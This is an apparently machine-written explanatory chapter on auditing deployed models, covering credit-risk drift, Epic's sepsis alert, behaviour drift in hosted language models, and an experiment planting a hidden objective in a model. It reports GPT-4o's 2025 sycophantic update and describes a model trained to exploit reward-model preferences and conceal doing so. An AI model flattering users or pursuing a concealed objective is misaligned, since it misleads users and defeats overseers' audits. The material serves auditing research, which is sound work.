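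The auditor recalculates the metric for several past years, using only what the bank knew at each date, and compares the results with the bank's reports. Those years should include both a period when borrowers or the economy clearly changed and a stable period. If the bank chose its threshold by looking at the same years, a good result is weak evidence that the threshold works, and the auditor needs to test it on a period the bank did not use.

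The replay can also reveal a moving baseline. Suppose the shift from the first example happened gradually over three years. Measured against the original baseline, the PSI reaches 0.135 by the end. If staff reset the baseline every year, each annual PSI is only about 0.015, so the drift never shows up.

To test the thresholds, the auditor injects known drift into a copy of the data from a quiet month and runs it through a test version of the monitoring system. One change might raise the debts of a tenth of the applicants, another might double the defaults among older loans, and a third might replace a feature with zeros, as a broken data feed could. The auditor repeats each change at several sizes on different random samples and records how often the alarm goes off, and how late. If the monitor catches all of 20 injected shifts of one size, the true miss rate for such shifts is below about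 15% with 95% confidence.

This step also shows how to interpret a monitor that raises no alarm. The credit study with the stable ranking found no strong evidence of a large change in the relation between features and outcomes. But when the researchers deliberately injected such a change, their test responded clearly only if the change was strong, so a weaker one could have been present in the original data. They also raised and lowered their cutoffs to check that the conclusion did not depend on the exact values. An auditor can do the same with a bank's limits in an afternoon.

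For each alarm in the last two years, the auditor checks the file for the date someone read it, the cause they found, what they decided, and whether anyone carried out the decision. Suppose nine of twelve files contain only the words "continue to monitor". This may have been the right decision, since inputs can drift harmlessly, but each file should then contain supporting evidence, such as a calibration check. The auditor should also look for limits that staff raised soon after an alarm.

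Alarm records don't include drift that the monitor missed. To find it, the auditor identifies the months in which losses were well above the forecast, then checks what the monitor showed when the bank made the loans behind those losses.

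## A hospital sepsis alert: accuracy after installation

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's severe reaction to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague and doctors can miss them. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model to help detect sepsis early. The model used the data in a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100, and updated it about every 15 minutes. If the score reached the hospital's threshold, the software alerted a nurse or doctor.

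Epic paid some hospitals that used its algorithms up to $1 million, according to *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a 2021 STAT News investigation. The payments came through an "honor roll" programme for hospitals that adopted Epic's tools. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and that hospitals could qualify with another company's sepsis model. Still, a hospital that wanted the money needed some sepsis model, and Epic's was free and already part of its records system.

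The model was only partly secret, although critics described it as fully so. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted characteristics much as OxRec does. Epic said that administrators at its customers could see the full formula and the inputs, but outsiders had no such access. Epic also gave customers its accuracy figures, but a hospital would have needed the underlying patient records to recompute them. A hospital could instead test the model on its own patients.

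### The Michigan test

In June 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. They took 38,455 stays at the university's own hospital system, Michigan Medicine, between December 2018 and October 2019, and compared the model's scores with who developed sepsis. With an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

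| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Of the 6,971 stays it flagged, 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

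Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first, and had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases. The AUC takes every threshold into account, so the choice of threshold cannot explain the score of 0.63.

Epic had a better point about the model's purpose, which was to find patients whom doctors would otherwise miss. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that the model would probably have identified 183 such patients. These patients had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time. The researchers counted them as evidence against the model because they made up only 7% of the sepsis cases. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged stays to find each one. Whether the checks are worthwhile depends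 on how long each takes and how many of the 183 patients would have done better with earlier treatment.

### Clues from doctors' own orders

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from timing. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and did not count alerts as successes if they came after a clinician had acted. Singh thinks Epic's definition is imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he does not call its analysis wrong.

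The original model also used antibiotics as an input. To see why this is a problem, suppose a simple rule flags every patient whose doctor has ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis. Doctors order cultures for 45 of those 50 and for 95 of the other 950. The rule catches 90% of the sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients, so its AUC is 0.90. But every alert goes to a doctor who already suspects an infection. Before anyone orders a culture, all 1,000 patients have the same score, so the AUC is 0.5.

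The Epic model showed a similar pattern. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes a later study of the model's scores for 77,000 adults in hospital. The AUC was 0.87 using scores from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 using only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 using only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Some decline is unavoidable because the record contains less information early in a stay, but with an AUC of 0.53, the model could hardly warn doctors of sepsis they did not already suspect.

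An auditor can look for this problem by listing the model's inputs and asking who creates each one and when, then recalculating the accuracy using only the scores from before the first relevant order.

### More alerts for fewer patients

Michigan Medicine switched the alerts off in April 2020, more than a year before the validation appeared. It had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier, and nurses were reporting too many alerts.

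Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the numbers supported the nurses. They applied the same threshold of 6 to scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, with at most one alert per patient per day:

| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
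| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

The share in the last column rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the healthier patients were no longer there. If alerts had stayed at 953 while the number of patients fell to 6,634, the share would have risen to about 14%. The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts a day.

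The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Many of the patients were very ill, so a larger share of the alerts may have been correct than before. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and even a correct alert takes a nurse's time.

A hospital that uses a fixed threshold does not control how many alerts its staff must handle. It could instead show staff only the 50 highest scores each day, but it would then miss more cases when more people were seriously ill. A reasonable compromise is to keep the threshold and require someone to review it when alert volume reaches a set limit. The timing of that review depends on how the limit is measured. A limit of 14% of patients would have triggered a review two weeks after the first case, while a limit of 1,200 alerts a day would have taken a week longer.

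### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Epic trained it to predict sepsis under a consensus definition called Sepsis-3, which roughly requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. Researchers count an infection as suspected when a doctor has ordered both a culture and antibiotics.

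*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. The new version did better at all four health systems in the study. Two more evaluations followed within months: *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026).

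| Study | Hospital visits | Retrained locally | Staff saw alerts | AUC per visit | Flagged visits with sepsis, when catching about 60% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 in four health systems | Yes | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 at Mass General Brigham | Yes | No | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 at Tufts Medicine | No | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

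These AUCs are much better than 0.63, but most alerts are still false. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varies a lot between hospitals. It was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Epic suggested starting at 25, which would have caught fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan and more than 60% at Emory.

The 60% figure excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if no blood count is available. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught 42% of cases (0.6 × 0.7). Doctors may well have recognised many of them on arrival without any help, but a hospital should know that the model does not cover them.

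An AUC per visit also doesn't show how accurate the model is as a series of alerts, which is how staff experience it. Tuttle and colleagues got their AUC of 0.86 by using only one score per visit, either the highest in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients who never developed it, the highest of the whole visit. They then tested, for every hour, how well the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and only 4% of alerts were right, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

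Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 on a similar hourly question. Local retraining of their model and differences in method may each explain part of the gap. The Tufts researchers calculated a separate AUC for each hour and averaged them, so giving higher scores in the first hours of a visit, when most sepsis begins, did not raise the model's AUC.

Many hospitals mute the alert for some hours after it goes off. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues recommends this, because an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts in their simulation. But with the same pause at Tufts, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alarms silenced the alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore measure accuracy with the muting on.

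### When the alert changes the outcome

Once staff act on a model's alerts, its measured accuracy can go wrong in either direction.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors respond quickly and prevent 20 of these cases. Only 20 of the flagged patients are then recorded as developing sepsis, so the model's positive predictive value appears to be 20%, not 40%. The more cases the doctors prevent, the lower this value falls. If the hospital then retrains the model on these records, it will learn that patients like the 20 whose sepsis was prevented are at low risk.

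The definition of sepsis can produce the opposite error. Suppose 20 of 100 flagged patients have sepsis, and another 15 have organ damage from another cause. Because of the alert, doctors order cultures and antibiotics for those 15 as a precaution. These 15 patients then meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, so the positive predictive value rises from 20% to 35% even though the model has found no additional cases.

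Wong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, since staff saw the alerts. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version went live, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. This is reassuring, but the rate could also have stayed similar because prevented cases and extra sepsis labels offset each other.

Death rates can also be misleading. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, Epic has cited research in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44%. Dutta and colleagues describe such a result from a before-and-after study and warn that greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases. For example, if 20 of 100 recorded patients die, the death rate is 20%. If staff also record 50 milder cases, two of whom die, the death rate falls to 22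 / 150, or about 15%, even if the alert has saved nobody.

The cleanest solution is to randomise. A hospital could show the alert on half its wards, chosen at random, and compare deaths among all patients, not only those diagnosed with sepsis.

### How many hospitals check

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of US hospitals used predictive models in their records systems in 2024. These are the shares of those hospitals that said they checked them:

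| Check | At least some models | All or most models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after installation | 79% | 58% |

Some accounts of the same survey make monitoring sound less common. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, write that 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models after installation. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration in hospitals* repeats this as "only 58.1%". The figure matches the share of hospitals that monitored all or most of their models, so it leaves out those that monitored only some.

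Even the higher figures are self-reported, and the survey's response rate was 51%. At 18% of hospitals using such models, the respondent, typically the chief information officer, did not know whether anyone monitored the models. An earlier analysis, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, found that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally than hospitals that used models from their records vendor. Yet in 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive models used some from their records vendor.

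### What the FDA requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts certain programs that support clinicians' decisions, so the agency may not have reviewed an alert in a hospital's records system.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how companies and hospitals measure the performance of AI devices in use, what prompts them to look more closely, and how they respond when performance gets worse. It noted that developers test many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The FDA stressed that the request was neither draft nor final guidance. Comments were due by 1 December 2025, and as of early December 2026 the agency does not appear to have issued guidance based on them. In November 2026 ECRI, a patient safety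 nonprofit, said it would work with the FDA to track AI devices in hospitals and was looking for hospitals to help develop a framework (Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026)).

The FDA has gone further on planned updates. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Such a plan could cover retraining a model at each hospital. It would not have helped in April 2020, when the patients changed without any change to the software.

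### What a local audit needs

A hospital has to define sepsis before it looks at any results. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 visits and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. The AUCs were 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94, so a hospital that chose its definition afterwards could pick one that gave a high AUC. Definitions that depend on doctors' orders also miss patients whom nobody treated. Doctors can find some of these patients by reviewing a random sample of records from patients who got neither an alert nor antibiotics.

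The hospital then needs a silent trial, in which the model scores current patients but staff do not see the scores. This tests the model on the real data feeds without the alert affecting patients' outcomes. At Mass General Brigham, a silent trial ran from March to August 2024, and the researchers recalculated accuracy every week to check for drift. They found none, though the trial lasted only five and a half months.

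They also tested whether the new version relied on doctors' orders. Using only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order made little difference. When they used only scores from before the first order for lactate, another blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Yet in the paper's discussion they report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with that drop.

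The length of a trial depends on the number of sepsis cases. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about 370 cases. If 3% of visits involve sepsis, that is roughly 12,000 visits. A group with 37 cases gives a margin of error of about 16 points, so small groups need a longer trial or data from several hospitals.

The model's accuracy can differ considerably between groups of patients. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Very few of them had sepsis, and they are fairly easy to rank below the seriously ill, so including them raises the overall score. The AUC was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. At Tufts, performance was similar for men and women but differed greatly by age. With a threshold of 25, the model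 flagged 32% of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, and under 1% of those younger than 34. It caught 67% of sepsis cases in the older group but only 35% in the younger one.

One named person on every shift needs the authority to switch the alert off. Health Data Management reports that Marcus Schabacker of ECRI has urged hospitals to settle this when they buy a device. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals using predictive models said more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating them. Sharing that responsibility may help with the evaluation but can slow an urgent decision. An auditor can test the arrangement by asking a night nurse whom to call if the alerts double, calling that person, and timing how long it takes to turn the alert off in a test system. The hospital also needs a plan for how staff will look for sepsis while the alert is off.

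## ChatGPT and Claude in 2025: changes in behaviour that tests missed

In April 2020 the sepsis model stayed the same while the hospital's patients changed. Companies that use a hosted language model, which runs on the supplier's computers, often face the reverse problem, called behaviour drift. The questions they send may stay the same for a year while the supplier retrains the model, replaces the software that runs it, or rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's text. A PSI calculated on those questions would stay near zero throughout.

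A supplier can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Some suppliers sell "pinned" versions that should stay fixed, but the software around a pinned model can still change. Customers usually cannot see the parameters or server logs, so most of what outsiders know about the incidents below comes from the suppliers.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model that people used through ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

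The problem came from reinforcement learning, a training stage in which the model writes replies, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

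Changes that are harmless on their own can together make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If another change raises that share to 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

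Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests of the model generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

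The user trial was weak evidence on this question. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ones. If people tend to reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

Before the release, an auditor could have found that none of the required tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged it. Hands-on testing did pick up a problem, but it could not block a launch by itself.

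OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and watched the early reactions over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle.

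The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality as reasons to block a launch even if the metrics looked good. Neither account gives the rate of sycophancy before or after the update, or the size of the user trial, so outsiders cannot recompute the results.

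In a later outside study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT in which a second model played a user drawn to conspiracies, delusions or pseudoscience. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn, weighted by severity, as its successor GPT-5. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. The 14 conversations with each model were deliberately difficult, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower.

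### Three faults in Claude's software

A few months later, users complained that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had got worse. The company had not retrained it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three faults in the software that runs the model:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5 August | About 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, start going to the wrong servers |
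| 25 and 26 August | Anthropic introduces two more faults |
| 29 August | A routine change in how requests are spread across servers makes the misrouting worse |
| 31 August | Misrouting reaches 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the second fault |
| 4 September | It corrects the routing and reverses the third fault for one model |
| 12 September | It reverses the third fault for another model |

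The misrouted requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Even a small share of misrouted requests can affect that many people, because heavy users send many requests. If 1% of requests were misrouted at random, someone who sent 36 would have a 30% chance of being affected. But the routing was "sticky", so after one request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had a much worse experience than the average suggests, while others noticed nothing.

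The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault made a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens sometimes return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden this fault, and engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The probation service's programmers also had two faults, one of which concealed the other.

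Anthropic says its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The problems must also have been hard to detect because they affected only a small share of requests. Suppose Claude gets 80% of test questions right on the correct servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, its average score falls by 0.16 percentage points, and if 16% do, by 3.2 points. A test of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so it would miss the first drop and might only just detect the second. A test on a separate server that was working correctly would not detect either drop.

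Users' complaints in early August looked like normal variation, and Anthropic began investigating only late that month, because the number of complaints kept growing. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. For the third fault, engineers eventually wrote a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors but not on Google's specialised chips. They never reproduced this fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

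Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault. The company said it had developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, and would run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use. It also added a check for unexpected characters.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

These measures did not prevent a similar episode the next spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the products around the model:

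- On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users preferred the better results, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
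- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. Weeks of internal tests had found no loss of quality. A broader set of tests, run during the investigation, included one that showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Users again complained first, and neither internal use nor evaluations initially reproduced the problems, partly because some staff were using a different version of Claude Code from the public. An unrelated change to the display also hid the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the public version and that it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

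The API, through which other companies' software calls Claude, was unaffected. A customer who tested only the API would have found nothing wrong while its programmers were complaining about Claude Code. Similarly, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through OpenAI's API as in the ChatGPT app, although OpenAI offers that API version for evaluating how the app's model behaves. A customer should therefore test the product that its staff use.

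### How a customer can detect a change

The simplest method is to keep a fixed set of prompts with known good answers and rerun it on a schedule. *PRISM* (2026), a system for testing company chatbots, does this every day, so staff learn within 24 hours if a test that used to pass now fails.

A single failure is weak evidence that a model has changed, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and presents this as a sign of an unannounced change by the supplier. Chance could equally explain it. If the model passes a test 90% of the time, a pass followed by a failure will happen 9% of the time even if the model has not changed. The customer has to run each prompt several times each day and compare the pass rates between days.

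Another approach is to test whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution, without judging if they are good. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two of last month's replies match in 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two of this month's, but an old and a new reply match in only 9. The distance between the months is then

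12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6

If the model had not changed, the distance would be about zero. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the customer repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two months and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the model has probably changed.

Gao and colleagues tested each model with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt, or 250 replies in total. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test detected changes such as compressed parameters with a median probability of 77.4%. In summer 2024 they ran it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and it flagged 11 as different from the version Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar.

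*You've Changed* (2025) applies a simpler test to features of the text, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of last month's replies and 55% of this month's are under 100 words, the gap is at least 25 percentage points. With 200 independent replies from each month, a gap above about 14 points would occur by chance only one time in twenty. A test of reply length might well have detected Anthropic's new length limits, but it would not detect worse advice of the same length.

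Cheaper tests use the probabilities behind the words. Some suppliers return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and compare the average log probabilities at different times. They tried this and two other methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models:

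| What the method compares | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log probabilities for one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Correct answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Texts, as in Gao and colleagues | 0.67 | $146 |

The AUC here measures how well each method tells altered models from unaltered ones. The researchers then checked 189 real services every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They contacted some of the suppliers, but none confirmed a change, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The method works only where suppliers return log probabilities. On one large marketplace, 23% of the services the researchers could reach did so.

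*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the words of a model's replies. The researchers look for prompts to which the model has two almost equally likely first tokens, even at the setting with the least randomness. A tiny change in the model's parameters breaks the tie, and one token then appears every time. They send five such prompts, three times each. If the model has not changed, the three replies to one prompt will agree by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. The method had an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while the next-best method that used only words had an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes at eight of 53 services. In one case, the supplier's public log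 showed that it had redirected customers to an entirely different model.

These tests might still have missed Anthropic's routing fault. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a check of 15 requests would have had an 11% chance of including at least one. The tests also can't distinguish a harmless software update from a harmful one, so an alarm is mainly a reason to start reading replies.

### Finding out what changed

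The customer can learn whether a change matters by having people grade a random sample of real conversations each month against fixed criteria. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants grade every reply for eight behaviours, including sycophancy, harmful advice and pushing back against the user, and rate the strength of each from 1 to 3. The two graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours, so a customer should first have its graders practise on the same examples.

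The researchers also compared their API results from October 2025 with another project's results from August, using GPT-5 as the grader for both. In August, the GPT-5 chat model had shown about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, though the model name had not changed. Differences between the two projects' methods could explain some of this, but GPT-4o got similar results in both months, which suggests that GPT-5 had changed.

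If the grader is a hosted model, it may drift too, so the customer should keep the old replies and regrade them alongside the new ones.

Each behaviour needs its own score. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested whether this affected their behaviour on other subjects. In a preliminary run, the overall score for seven traits did not change, although the score for not seeking extra resources or influence fell by about 18 percentage points. An 18-point fall in one of seven scores lowers the average by only 2.6 points, and a 3-point rise in each of the other six would cancel it. Sycophancy in the GPT-4o update was even harder to see in an average because no release test measured it.

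An average over many questions can also hide changes in behaviour. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 public test questions 50 times each on three successive OpenAI models. They counted a question as changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but the newer model did reliably better on only 34 of the 300 prompts in that test and reliably worse on 25. A customer whose work resembles those 25 prompts would have been worse off with the upgrade.

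The size of a measured decline also depends on the scoring rule. The same score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored superficial differences in format. Someone reading the replies might not notice any decline, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

Separate scores require more data, particularly for rare behaviour. Kaplan calculates that a tester needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. Rewording the same few questions adds less information than it seems to, because a model tends to answer every wording alike. For more common behaviour, 30 questions with six wordings each were enough to detect a shift of 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. Halving the smallest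 detectable shift takes four times as many questions.

One of those settings is whether the model reasons before it answers. When three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, one of Kaplan's models looked almost unchanged with reasoning on. Without reasoning, its share of acceptable answers about resources and influence was 30 percentage points lower than after training on correct advice alone. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of this difference, so a move from high to medium effort, like Anthropic's in March 2026, would probably not have revealed it. A company that turns reasoning off to save money should repeat its tests first.

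## An experiment in finding a language model's hidden objective

Repeated tests can show that a language model's behaviour has changed, but not why it behaves as it does. Shapley values can at least partly explain a credit score, because the model takes a fixed list of features and returns one number. They are harder to apply to a language model, which takes text of any length and returns more text. A 1,000-word prompt has 2^1000 possible subsets of words, most of them gibberish, and a 500-word reply has no single number to divide up.

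An auditor could calculate how much each word of the prompt contributed to the probability of one word in the reply, but this may not fully explain why the model chose that word. If a model adds chocolate to an omelette recipe, the calculation might attribute most of the probability of "chocolate" to the word "recipe", perhaps correctly. The auditor would still need to know how training led the model to connect recipes with chocolate.

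Auditors of language models therefore rely on other evidence:

- the reasoning that the model writes before its answer
- readings of its internal activity
- its training data
- its behaviour under many different prompts

To measure how well auditing methods work, researchers need a model whose flaw they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues from Anthropic and other organisations gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

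### How the researchers planted the objective

The objective concerned reward models, programs that rate a language model's replies during training in place of human raters. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on texts that included invented documents about a fictional scientific paper attributed to the University of Oxford. The fictional paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor.

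In the next stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

The researchers held back the other five habits to find out what the model had learned. The model displayed those five too, which would not be expected if it had merely picked up 47 separate habits. It had apparently learned the more general habit of doing whatever reward models were supposed to like.

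### What the four teams found

The teams did not know the objective or how the model had acquired it. Three of them had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read replies like an ordinary customer, did not find it.

The winners used several methods, including sparse autoencoders (which break a model's internal activity into more readable parts), prompts designed to make the model reveal its hidden objective, and searches of the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the successful interpretability tools worked in this game by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the data behind it.

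The data mattered so much because it helped auditors connect the model's habits. An auditor with only the replies might notice that the model adds chocolate to recipes, asks for tips and rarely sends people to a doctor. These habits have no obvious connection until the auditor finds a document that lists them all as preferences of reward models.

The game does not prove that the fourth team failed for lack of access. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one in four chance of it being this team. The fourth team also lacked both the parameters and the data, so we can't tell from its failure which it needed more.

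### How a sparse autoencoder works

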